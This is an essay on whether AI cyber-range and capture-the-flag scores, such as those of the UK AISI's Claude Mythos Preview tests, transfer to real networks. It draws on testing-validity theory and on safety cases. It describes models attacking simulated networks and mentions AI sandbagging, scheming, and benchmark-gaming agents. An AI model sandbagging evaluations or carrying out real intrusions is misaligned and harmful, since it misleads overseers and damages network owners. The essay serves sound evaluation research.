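# External validity of AI capability benchmarks used in deployment decisions, with cyber ranges as the worked case

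## Why a laboratory score does not settle a deployment decision

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Developers and governments consult the scores when making deployment decisions, which cover whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards (the refusals, filters and account controls that limit misuse). These decisions concern the world outside the laboratory where the tasks run. External validity is the degree to which a result holds for systems, attackers, settings and outcomes other than those in the test. Tests of hacking ability are a useful worked case because governments have acted on them and people who defend real networks have publicly disputed what they show.

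### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks", but declined to release it to the public. *Mythos And AI Hacking* (Vickers, 2026) reports that the company instead gave access to selected organisations, including the largest American technology firms, through a programme named Project Glasswing.

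The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested the model the same month. On one simulated company network, it completed an attack from start to finish in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. AISI concluded in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. AISI could not "say for sure" whether it could attack well-defended systems. The simulated networks had no active defenders (people or systems that notice an attack under way and respond to it). They also lacked defensive software that real companies often run, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

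Officials passed the finding on within days. Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter from two ministers to business leaders, warned that AI models were becoming able to do work that once required rare expertise. They cited AISI's estimate that the capabilities of the leading models were doubling every four months, down from eight. Black (2026), writing to operators of essential services on behalf of the communications regulator Ofcom, cited the same evaluation in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*. The ministers did not repeat AISI's caveat about well-defended systems, but it had little bearing on their argument, because they wrote that attackers go where defences are weakest and that most successful attacks exploit things like outdated software and weak passwords.

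Richard Horne, who heads the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sounded less alarmed than some other officials. *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (Manthorpe, 2026) reports that he called such models "warning shots" in an interview, but did not consider AI a national security threat at that point because the models were exposing more weaknesses rather than inventing new attacks.

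Many security practitioners thought the reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model was stronger than the evidence supported. In Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, granted that the model was a real technical advance but said that what people knew about its performance in the field did not justify the response. A vulnerability researcher with early access said that AI had been finding more flaws than anyone could handle "for months if not years". The hard part was validating, ranking and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, pointed out that criminals had become very good without AI, that some ransomware attacks took under an hour, and that most threats still involved no AI. The computing power the model required also limited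 who could use it, though Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected that barrier to fall quickly.

But Reuters also reported that experts who had used the model in controlled settings said it made them much better at finding vulnerabilities, and that banks were working through scores of weaknesses. On 11 May Google announced that it had detected a major cybercrime group using AI to find a previously unknown software flaw and planning to exploit it on a mass scale, the first case of its kind.

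The two camps disagree less than they may seem to. AISI did not claim that its result carried over to well-defended companies, and Evans did not claim to have shown that it doesn't. They differ over what to do in the meantime and which facts matter most. If weak targets are plentiful, the ministers' warning holds even if every well-run bank is safe. If attackers were never short of flaws to exploit, a model that finds more of them may change little. Kaiser's remark about ransomware supports either view, because it suggests that attackers can do without the model and that many real defences are no better than the ones AISI simulated. Tests over the following months did not settle the question. By December, two newer models had solved a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route, as AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the NCSC had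 published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability* (2026). But that range was still a simulation, and AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

### Three kinds of cyber test

Evaluators measure hacking ability in three main ways. The simplest is a question set, which tests knowledge of subjects such as network protocols, cryptography and the behaviour of malicious software, but not the ability to use that knowledge in an attack. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, find question sets useful early in development, for instance to check whether a new version performs worse than the last, but doubt that question sets alone reflect an attacker's competence.

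A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle in which the model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. But each task tests a particular skill in isolation, while a real intrusion requires a sequence of dozens of actions across many machines.

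A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which evaluators can run an attack safely and score its progress. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. A longer test exposes failures that a short puzzle cannot. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open benchmark built from several ranges, models completed a fair share of realistic attack tasks, but their results varied between runs. They also missed hidden ways in and triggered honeypots, which are decoy systems that defenders set up to expose intruders.

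These kinds of test overlap. Jackson and colleagues list one well-known benchmark, Cybench, under both capture-the-flag tests and simulated environments. An evaluator therefore has to look at what a test actually contains.

Scores affect release decisions mostly through rules that developers write for themselves. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe the usual pattern as "if-then", meaning that if a test shows a model has reached a stated level of dangerous capability, the developer applies a stated set of protections. Meta's rules, for example, link the automated takeover of a fully patched company network to an ability to solve complex capture-the-flag tasks at a professional level, which is a large inference to draw from puzzles. Developers can also limit access or add safeguards rather than simply release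 or withhold a model. In June 2026, according to Clyde & Co's *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic supplied Claude Mythos 5 to selected defenders and infrastructure providers while it offered Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with additional safeguards, for general use.

### From score to harm

Several things must happen before a model's ability turns into damage. The model must be able to do the task. An attacker must get access to it and choose to use it. The attack must then work against a target that somebody is defending, and the intrusion must lead to a loss. Murray and colleagues put the later links into a form that allows calculation. For a given type of attack, in simplified form:

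expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × loss per successful attack

Expected loss is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the loss per success, so a model with the same benchmark score can add more or less to it depending on who can use the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If a new model doubles the chance of success and all 100 groups use it, the loss rises to $20 million. If account controls keep it from all but 10 of them, the loss rises to $11 million.

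The score is most directly evidence of a model's ability, but it is usually only a lower bound on that ability. AISI capped each range attempt at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and found that performance was still improving at the cap. A better-funded attacker might therefore get more out of the same model. Any score partly reflects elicitation, meaning the tools, prompts and computing budget used to bring out a model's best performance.

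No cyber range can measure whether attackers will get hold of a model and want to use it, but some plainly do. Jackson and colleagues recount two cases from 2025 that Anthropic investigated. In one, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI for 80–90% of the tactical work of a spying campaign. The criminal case also shows a gap in tests of a model working alone, because a person supplied the aims and a cover story. The relevant measure there is uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than without it.

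There is some experimental evidence that defending a network greatly reduces AI attackers' success, by an amount that varies from network to network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers against simulated networks, first undefended and then with AI agents as defenders. Attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time without defenders and 0–55% of the time with them. In one military scenario, the defender kept the attacker off all 15 machines. In a company scenario, it cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and tripled the time the attacker needed. But these defenders were AI agents in a laboratory, so the figures do not show how well the security team of a hospital or a bank would perform.

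People mostly have to guess about the remaining links. Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts to estimate how specific benchmark scores would change each factor in one attack scenario. The experts' estimates varied far more on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the size of the loss than on the chance of success. Part of this difference arises because a probability, unlike a count of attackers, cannot exceed one. Still, the experts disagreed most about quantities that a benchmark does not measure. Across nine scenarios, most of which used estimates from simulated experts, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

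### Construct, criterion and external validity

Psychologists and educational testers developed terms for these problems long before anyone tested an AI model, and a driving test illustrates what the terms mean.

The construct is the ability that a test is meant to measure, in this case safe driving without supervision. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the result as a measure of that ability. A written test on road signs would have little construct validity here, however fairly examiners marked it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The review covered language-model benchmarks of all kinds and gives no separate rate for cyber tests.

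A criterion is an outcome outside the test that scores can be checked against, such as crashes for a driving test or, perhaps, recorded attacks for a cyber test. Criterion validity is how well scores match a criterion measured at the same time (concurrent validity) or predict a later one (predictive validity). *Attempts at the practical on-road driving test and the hazard perception test* (2011) followed 20,822 young drivers in New South Wales. Those who had failed the road test at least four times had 1.79 times the crash risk of those who passed at the first attempt. In *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015) found that Queensland drivers who failed a video test of spotting hazards were 25% more likely to crash in the following year, with a margin of error from 6% to 48%.

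A British study found that differences among drivers can hide a link between test faults and later accidents, a complication that matters for AI. *Driving Tests*, by Baughan and Sexton, matched the test records of 29,559 new drivers with the accidents they reported in their first six months. Men who had passed with many minor faults had no more accidents than other men, and among women the link was weak. But the drivers with many faults also drove less, and less often in the dark. After Baughan and Sexton allowed for age, mileage and night driving, more faults were associated with more accidents.

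A capable model that few attackers can access is much like a poor driver who stays at home. Incident records may show almost no harm, but the model may still be dangerous if more attackers gain access. Baughan and Sexton warn against relying on drivers to limit their own driving, a control that nobody understands well and that any driver could abandon at will.

External validity is the extent to which a test result holds outside the test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes two reasons why an AI test result may not carry over. The first is that the situation may differ, as when a laboratory network has no defenders. The second is that the subject may differ from those the test was designed for. A dog, for example, would score nothing on a written intelligence test even though it has some intelligence. This second problem can also make a model look more capable than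 it is. A person who solves expert security puzzles has usually picked up other skills of an intruder, such as caution about being noticed, but evaluators cannot assume that a model has them.

The problem an evaluator faces depends partly on the claim being made. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a cap on tokens. If the claim is about what a model can do at its best, a tight cap makes the measurement invalid. If the claim is only about how the model performs under that cap, the measurement is valid, but it may not hold for anyone with a larger token budget.

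### Evidence for transfer and evidence against it

People who cite a range score as proof that companies are in danger need to argue that the result transfers to real networks, and people who dismiss the score need an argument too. Those who say "it was only a simulation" are in effect predicting that real defenders will notice the attack and act in time. AISI's list of missing defences is a reason to expect lower success on a real network, but it does not show how much lower.

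Claims that a model cannot do something are particularly unreliable. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range built around industrial control systems. AISI cautioned that this did not show that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. The following month, according to AISI, a newer version of the same model completed the range in three of ten attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that benchmarks often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, but also that it is very hard to prove that a system cannot perform a dangerous task, because test results depend so much on the examples and prompts that testers use.

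Evidence that laboratory performance transfers to the real world would include success against active defenders, success on real systems whose owners have agreed to the test, or signs of the capability in incident records. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for including active defenders in future evaluations. Failure under those same conditions would be evidence against transfer if the evaluators had made a serious effort to elicit the capability and the reason for the failure was likely to persist. A list of differences between the laboratory and the real world is not enough to show whether performance transfers, so on that basis alone the answer remains unknown.

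A developer still has to make a decision under that verdict, and caution has drawbacks too. Horne argued in April that these models' ability to find flaws in code could ultimately be good for security, The Record reported. Cisco's chief security officer, Anthony Grieco, told Reuters that Mythos scanned large amounts of code much faster and helped experienced staff cut down on false alarms. A developer that withholds such a tool because it wrongly assumes laboratory results transfer to real networks deprives defenders of it, while one that releases the tool because it wrongly assumes they don't transfer gives it to attackers.

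## Stating the claim and the argument behind it

Evaluators can't check the claims "the model is dangerous" or "the model is safe" against evidence, because neither specifies who would use the model, against whom and with what result. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) advises evaluators to decide first whether a claim is about something they can observe directly, such as how often a model takes over a particular network, or an ability they can only infer, such as skill at attacking companies. The further the claim goes beyond what they measured, the more evidence it needs. In the paper's example, a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that it can also solve textbook linear algebra exercises requires little further evidence, while claiming that it reasons like a human expert requires much more. A benchmark too narrow to support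 the claim about reasoning may still support the claim about exercises. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes the same trade-off for machine-learning benchmarks in general.

One score can also serve several purposes, and evidence for one may not carry over to the rest. In the chapter *Validity*, the American standards for educational and psychological testing apply the word to an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, not to the test itself. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, illustrate this with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors find it useful for following the disease after diagnosis and treatment, but it has lost favour for screening because levels are often high in men without cancer, many of whom then have needless biopsies. Likewise, a range score might justify telling companies to update their software but not withholding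 a model from them.

### From score to decision

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, by the testing theorist Michael Kane (2013), sets out a two-step method for explaining and checking the reasoning that links a score to its use. The evaluator first writes an interpretation/use argument, which states what the score is supposed to mean, what decision will rest on it and which assumptions lie in between. The evaluator then builds a validity argument by gathering evidence on whether those assumptions hold. According to *The interpretation-use argument* (Raymond, Dai and McAllister, 2024), researchers in medical education often skimp on the first step and report whatever evidence was easy to collect. An AI developer could make the same mistake by documenting at length how reliably it scored a test while never discussing whether real networks resemble the simulated one.

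Raymond and colleagues lay out each inference in a form that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin devised for everyday arguments. In Toulmin's example, someone concludes that Harry is a British subject (the claim) because he was born in Bermuda (the datum). The warrant is the general rule that connects the two, that people born in Bermuda are usually British subjects. Nationality law is the backing for that rule. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the rule fails, such as Harry having become an American citizen. In a longer argument, the claim from one inference becomes the datum for the next.

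Kane usually describes four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. AISI's April 2026 test, in which Claude Mythos Preview completed the range The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, can serve as an example.

Scoring turns what the model did into a number. The warrant is that the range's record of completed steps captures what happened. This warrant would fail if, for example, the model had reached the last step through a bug in the simulation. The natural backing is a check of the logs.

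Generalisation extends the result to other attempts and tasks that the test could equally well have included. Its warrant is that the evaluators' sample was large and varied enough. Three successes in ten independent attempts on one cyber range give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the model's true success rate there. More attempts would narrow the interval, but evaluators would have to test the model on other ranges to find out whether this one happened to suit it.

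Extrapolation is the step from the test to the real world, and most questions of external validity arise here. The warrant is that whatever let the model succeed in the simulation would also let it succeed against a real company. An obvious rebuttal is that a real company may have defenders. Cook and Hatala point out that people almost always use simulations as stand-ins for something they care about more, so this step is hard to avoid, but it is also hard to support. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that complex, interactive environments are hard to approximate in evaluations, which limits what anyone can infer from the results about real-world effects. Running the same range more times would not help, because that strengthens only the generalisation.

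The decision inference goes from expected performance to action. Someone who argues for restricting a model assumes that the restriction would prevent more harm than it causes. That assumption is wrong if attackers can easily get an equally capable model elsewhere, or if defenders lose more than attackers do. Raymond and colleagues explain that language testers examine separately whether the cut-off score is defensible and whether using the test does any good, because they can learn whether it does good only once the test is in use.

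Kane offered the four inferences as examples, and evaluators can add others. Language testers often begin by checking that the tasks represent the activity they want to measure, which for a range means comparing them with what intruders do. Cook and Hatala recommend that evaluators identify the most doubtful assumptions and test those first. They find Kane's scheme more helpful for this than Samuel Messick's, which sorts validity evidence by kind. For AISI's result, the most doubtful assumption is in the extrapolation, at least if the decision concerns companies that defend themselves.

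### What may differ between test and target

To examine the extrapolation, an evaluator needs a list of the ways in which the test and the target setting may differ. The psychologist Lee Cronbach provided headings for such a list. According to *Experiments and Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), he described every experiment by its units (those who receive a treatment), treatments, observations (which later writers often call "outcomes") and settings. He used "utos" for the particular cases in the study, "UTOS" for the whole domain that the question is about, and a starred version for cases that nobody observed directly. Shadish and colleagues say they simplified the scheme, whose definitions were not always consistent.

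The headings fit a cyber test with a little adjustment. In an uplift study, the units are people and the treatment is access to a model. When a model attacks alone, the unit is less obvious, and the table uses the unit heading for the attacker.

| Heading | AISI's test in April 2026 | A real attack on a company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units: the attacker | The model alone, set up by AISI's staff | A criminal or state group that picks the target and can step in |
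| Treatment: the model version and its equipment | Claude Mythos Preview, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Perhaps a later version, with other tools, another budget and safeguards switched on |
| Outcomes | Steps completed out of 32 | Stolen data, a ransom payment or days of lost business |
| Setting: the network | One simulated network, with a way in provided | Many different networks, some easier to cross and some with no usable route |
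| Setting: the defender | Nobody responding, and no penalty for setting off alarms | Detection software and, at some companies, staff who act on its alerts |

*External Validity* (Findley, Kikuta and Denly, 2021) adds time and mechanisms to Cronbach's headings. Time matters because a score can go out of date when companies fix flaws or developers replace models. The mechanism is how the treatment produces the outcome, and knowing it helps an evaluator judge which differences matter. If a model crossed a simulated network mainly by finding carelessly stored passwords, then a real company's password habits matter a great deal, while the number of machines it has may matter little.

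Findley and colleagues also distinguish generalisability (inference from a sample to the population it came from) from transportability (inference to a different population). Inference from a range to real companies is transportability, which they consider harder in general. AISI's network is a simulation, not a sample from the networks of British companies, so no statistical theory of sampling covers this inference. An examination board has an easier task because, in Kane's account as *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* describes it, the tasks that an exam might have contained are a subset of the tasks that people want to know about.

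Researchers in other fields rarely argue this step properly. Findley and colleagues coded more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals and found that about 65% mentioned external validity, but only a handful contained a dedicated discussion of it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that each study state the people, task, organisation and version of the AI system to which its findings apply, and what further evidence would extend them. The advice concerns trials with human participants, but it would improve a report on a cyber range too.

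### The cyber inability safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for hacking ability. It is an inability argument, in which the developer tries to show that the model could not cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. The paper states each assumption behind an inference as a "side-claim", which is similar to Toulmin's warrant, and lists possible failures as "defeaters", which resemble his rebuttals.

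The argument starts from the objective that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues state the threshold for unacceptable risk in words because they think nobody can yet reliably connect test results to a numerical one. They then separate conventional attacks from new kinds that AI might make possible. No one can write a test for an unknown kind of attack, so the developer promises to watch for them, revise the safety case and take the model offline in an emergency. They acknowledge that harm could come faster than the response, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw its own product.

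For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each combining an attacker, a means of doing harm and a target. In the worked example, a person without technical expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled class of attacker. The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models. The reasoning is that an AI model too weak for those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

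Next the developer picks proxy tasks, which stand in for the real attack in a test. Goemans and colleagues use two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them. To set the pass mark, evaluators would ideally measure how non-experts and apprentices perform with only internet search for help.

The developer then chooses an evaluation setting based on the risk model. The model may work alone, with some human oversight, or with people in an uplift experiment. A developer may need more than one setting, because an attacker with technical skills could build an automated agent that achieves more than they would by chatting with the model.

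Last, the developer has to show that the model did not lift the non-expert to the apprentice's level in the task results, and that the evaluators did not miss ability that was there. They could miss it because they elicited it poorly or because the model deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Goemans and colleagues suggest an independent review of the elicitation, including transcripts of individual runs.

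External validity matters most where the developer replaces the risk model with proxy tasks, because results on puzzles are then used to support a conclusion about infrastructure. That inference requires that failure on the puzzles is a strong sign of failure in a realistic attack, and that the pass mark corresponds to a level of skill that would help a real attacker. Goemans and colleagues propose to support these two claims with expert judgement and experiments, but concede that volunteers in a study may not have the motives or face the constraints of real attackers. An evaluator under commercial pressure might also choose tasks that the model does badly. Scoring skills separately may also miss what a model can do when it combines them.

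The rule of testing the easiest risk models also depends on external validity, because it works only if what is easy for people is also easy for models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that cyber evaluations can understate the risk when an AI system fails at something a person could easily handle. Such a system could fail the "easy" scenario and still be useful in a harder one, particularly to an attacker who can help it past the step it failed.

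*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) reports that safety cases have since become prominent in leading developers' policies and in international research agendas, and calls for the people who write them to learn more from established safety engineering. Google DeepMind published an inability case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They found it unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a model, but they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it in a deployment decision or meant it only as research.

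Several of their complaints fall under Cronbach's headings. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" (the outcome), or made clear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory (the treatment). The case covered "internal deployment", which might have meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees (the setting). The reviewers also asked what behaviour would show that the case no longer held.

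The reviewers disputed DeepMind's premise that a model must be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do severe harm. A single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million computers in 2024, and erroneous code cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012. These examples weaken the premise because they show that ordinary oversight can miss one very damaging change. They don't refute it, though, since both were accidents and Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

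Developers of the strongest AI models can no longer plausibly make a general claim that their models are unable to hack. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues still called autonomous attacks by AI systems speculative. Since AISI's tests, developers of these models have had to limit the claim to harder targets, or argue instead that safeguards prevent the harm or that the model would behave well despite being able to cause it.

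### One claim, stated both ways

Suppose an evaluator wants to know what AISI's April result implies for medium-sized companies with ordinary defences. A claim of transfer could read:

> In the six months after the test, a criminal with little technical skill who used the tested version of Claude Mythos Preview to attack British companies, starting with a way into the network, would gain full control of the network in at least one attempt in twenty. The criminal would use the model without safeguards and with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The companies would have 50 to 250 employees and run standard detection software, but have no security staff at night.

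The corresponding claim of no transfer is:

> Under the same conditions, the criminal would gain full control in fewer than one attempt in twenty.

The company size and the success rate are invented, and a real evaluator would choose them to suit the decision. The two claims contradict each other, so one of them is true, but the evidence may not show which.

Anyone who claims that the range result transfers to real companies has to answer several rebuttals. Detection software might stop the attack long before the last step. AISI's range had a route to full control, but a particular company may have none. A criminal may be unable to set up the model as well as AISI's staff did. The evaluator has to show only that these differences together would not push the success rate below one in twenty. The small number of attempts, however, leaves the true success rate on the range uncertain. If it is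 30%, the rate at real companies could be a sixth of that and the claim would just hold. If it is 7%, there is almost no room for real companies to be harder to attack.

Someone who claims that the result does not transfer also has rebuttals to answer. The detection software may be badly configured, or staff may not read its alarms for hours. The range did not penalize noise, so the model had no reason to avoid it, and might manage to be quiet if told to. The criminal could help when the model gets stuck. Some companies can probably be taken over in far fewer than 32 steps. In the Dynamic Cyber Ranges experiments, some AI attackers succeeded despite AI defenders.

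Both claims specify the number of tokens, so a larger budget does not rebut either one. But a government worried about a hostile state would need a different claim, because such a state could afford far more tokens. The April evidence did not establish either claim about these companies. AISI's own conclusion was about small, weakly defended networks and required much less extrapolation.

Now suppose that the model had failed all ten attempts. To conclude that it cannot take over real companies, we would have to assume that a model able to do so would also have taken over the simulated one. That assumption holds only if the range was no harder than the real networks and the evaluators got at least as much out of the model as an attacker would. If the range offers one long route and a company has several short ones, a model can fail the range and still take over the company. The ten failures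 could also be due to chance, since it would take about 70 in a row to rule out a success rate of one in twenty with the usual confidence.

How hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on the attacker in the claim. Goemans and colleagues accept modest elicitation for unsophisticated attackers. For sophisticated ones, they want evaluators to give the model tools, train it further on relevant examples and keep improving the set-up until the gains become small. Even then, a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on, so they suggest setting the pass mark cautiously. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, for some models, outside groups reportedly brought out more hacking ability than pre-release tests had found, by adding scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

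A success, by contrast, shows real-world ability only if the test was no easier than reality. AISI's range has no defenders, so a success there is weaker evidence that the model could do the same on a real network. The lack of defenders makes a failure stronger evidence of inability, because a model that repeatedly fails to cross an undefended network, after a serious effort at elicitation, will probably do no better when someone is defending a similar one.

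## Checking what the score measures with Messick's six aspects

An argument from a score to a decision can omit a step its author never thought of. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, found such a gap in one of Kane's examples. Kane listed seven assumptions behind using an algebra test to place students in remedial algebra or calculus, but none concerned whether it made sense to add up the marks. A total lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. Messick proposed six aspects of validity as a checklist for catching such omissions.

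Testers used to choose among separate types of validity. They judged a school examination by its content and a hiring test by how well it predicted performance at work. According to Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, a committee of the American Psychological Association added the term "construct validity" in the early 1950s. Messick later made it the only type. In his essay *Validity*, he treated everything else as evidence for or against a single judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions that people base on a score. Messick (1988), in *Meaning and Values in Test Validation*, included actions because people use scores to make decisions, so a theory of validity has to cover ethics as well as science.

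Messick distinguished two threats to a score's meaning. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test is too narrow and omits important parts of the ability. A hacking test in which nobody looks for the intruder, for example, leaves out stealth. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores differ consistently for reasons unrelated to the ability. It can make a test too hard, as when a wordy science paper lowers the scores of pupils who know the science but read poorly, or too easy, as when some pupils have already read the comprehension passage. Similarly, a model might fail a range because its command-line tool cuts off long outputs, or pass because the designers left a password where no real employee would. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) reports an extreme case from outside security, in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline booking tasks.

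Repeating the test fixes neither problem, because the distortion recurs every time. Realistic simulations are especially likely to contain stray clues, since designers use clues to make a complicated scene manageable. But what counts as irrelevant depends on the claim. Reading skill contaminates a test of scientific knowledge, unless the test is for a job that requires both. Similarly, if criminals would use the same clumsy tool as the evaluators, the difficulty it adds is relevant because they would face it too.

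### Content: which parts of an attack the range contains

The content aspect concerns the choice of tasks. Evaluators have to define what the ability includes, then show that the tasks fall within that definition and cover all the important parts. For a cyber range, that means comparing its steps with what intruders do.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), provides a basis for the comparison. It uses Lockheed Martin's seven-stage model of an attack. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat intelligence staff had catalogued. From these and other incident records, they identified seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and the exploitation of previously unknown flaws. The table gives examples from their records and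 adds what a range can easily omit at each stage.

| Stage | Attackers' use of AI | What a range may omit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Researching a target's staff, systems and known flaws | Choosing a victim and studying its people |
| Weaponisation | Extending malicious software, inventing company profiles | Preparing tools and a cover story in advance |
| Delivery | Making fraudulent business emails more persuasive | Getting in, if the model starts with access |
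| Exploitation | Researching weaknesses in routers and remote-access software | Flaws that nobody planted |
| Installation | Quietly adding software to a victim's systems | Keeping access for weeks, if a run lasts hours |
| Command and control | Looking up commands for managing a victim's machines | Hiding traffic, if nobody is watching |
| Actions on objectives | Finding sensitive documents, copying email | Theft or extortion, if the test ends at control of the network |

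AISI's April 2026 test barely measured delivery or stealth, because it provided initial access and did not penalize noisy activity. Leaving out delivery does not weaken a claim about attackers who already have access, but the lack of any need for stealth affects every claim about a network with working detection.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI tests generally concentrated on exploitation and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access once inside). Their own tasks show that including a stage in a test may not be enough to measure skill at it. They tried 50 unpublished puzzles and simulated environments on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now long out of date. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at operational security, which includes avoiding discovery, and in 6.25% of attempts at exploiting flaws. But they suspected that it did better on the stealth tasks partly because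 those needed fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. If so, some of the gap reflected typing accuracy rather than skill at stealth.

Coverage also depends on how tasks are weighted. Messick notes that testers can judge a task's importance by how often people do it or by how well it separates experts from others, and that the two usually favour different tasks. A range built on frequency would consist largely of routine work. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for the stages that hold attackers back by studying breach timelines and asking experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past attacks. These bottlenecks seem the better guide to whether a model would let new people mount serious attacks, because making an already cheap step cheaper does little for them. Frequency matters more if the worry is one group attacking a thousand companies at once. Neither weighting should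 rest on the 12,000 attempts alone, because they include only what Google could see and show where attackers tried AI, which may not be where it helped them.

An evaluator could ask incident responders who did not help build the range to assign each step to a stage, and then publish which stages have few or no steps. Even a range with many steps fails on the content aspect if most of them exercise the same skill.

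### Substantive: how the model gets through

For the substantive aspect, Messick wanted a theory of the processes behind a score and evidence that test-takers use them. This matters for cyber ranges because a model can finish one without doing what an intruder does. Psychologists gather such evidence by tracking people's eye movements, timing their answers or asking them to think aloud. Evaluators of AI have a full log of commands and sometimes the model's written reasoning, though that reasoning may leave out what determined the model's choices.

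If a model finds an administrator's password in a file, the evaluator can check the log to see whether it searched the places where people tend to leave passwords or opened the right file at once. Opening it at once suggests that the model had seen the range in its training data or that the file's name gave the answer away. The evaluator can then rename the machines, move the password and run the test again. A sharp fall in the success rate would mean that the original score depended on those details. Cheating and awareness of being tested can also make the score a poor measure of the skill, and need separate checks.

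A model doesn't have to work the way a person would. It might try hundreds of entry points in a minute, which no human intruder would have the patience to do. This tactic is part of the model's ability if it would also work on a real network, but not if it works only because the range left out monitoring.

Evaluators should read the failures just as closely. Gemini 2.0 Flash often used wrong options or invented parameters, and at other times fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations of the same idea. A moderately skilled criminal working with the model could correct a wrong option in seconds but might not have a better plan. Two models with the same low score could therefore pose quite different risks when a criminal uses them.

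### Structural: what a count of steps means

Messick's structural aspect concerns whether a score combines performances in the same way that the skills themselves combine. AISI reports how many of a range's 32 steps a model completes, which counts every step equally. But one step might be listing the machines on a network and another finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. A model that goes from 10 steps to 12 by completing the hardest step may have improved more than one that goes from 12 to 20 by completing easy steps.

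Averaging over several runs loses more information. A model that takes over the whole network in five runs out of ten and stops at step 4 in the others averages 18 steps, the same as a model that stops at step 18 every time and never takes over the network.

The steps also depend on each other, unlike the questions in an algebra test. Brilliance at step 30 is no use to a model that cannot pass step 9. Suppose that a model must complete 32 steps in order and passes each with the same probability *p*, independently of the rest. Then:

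chance of completing all 32 steps = *p*³²

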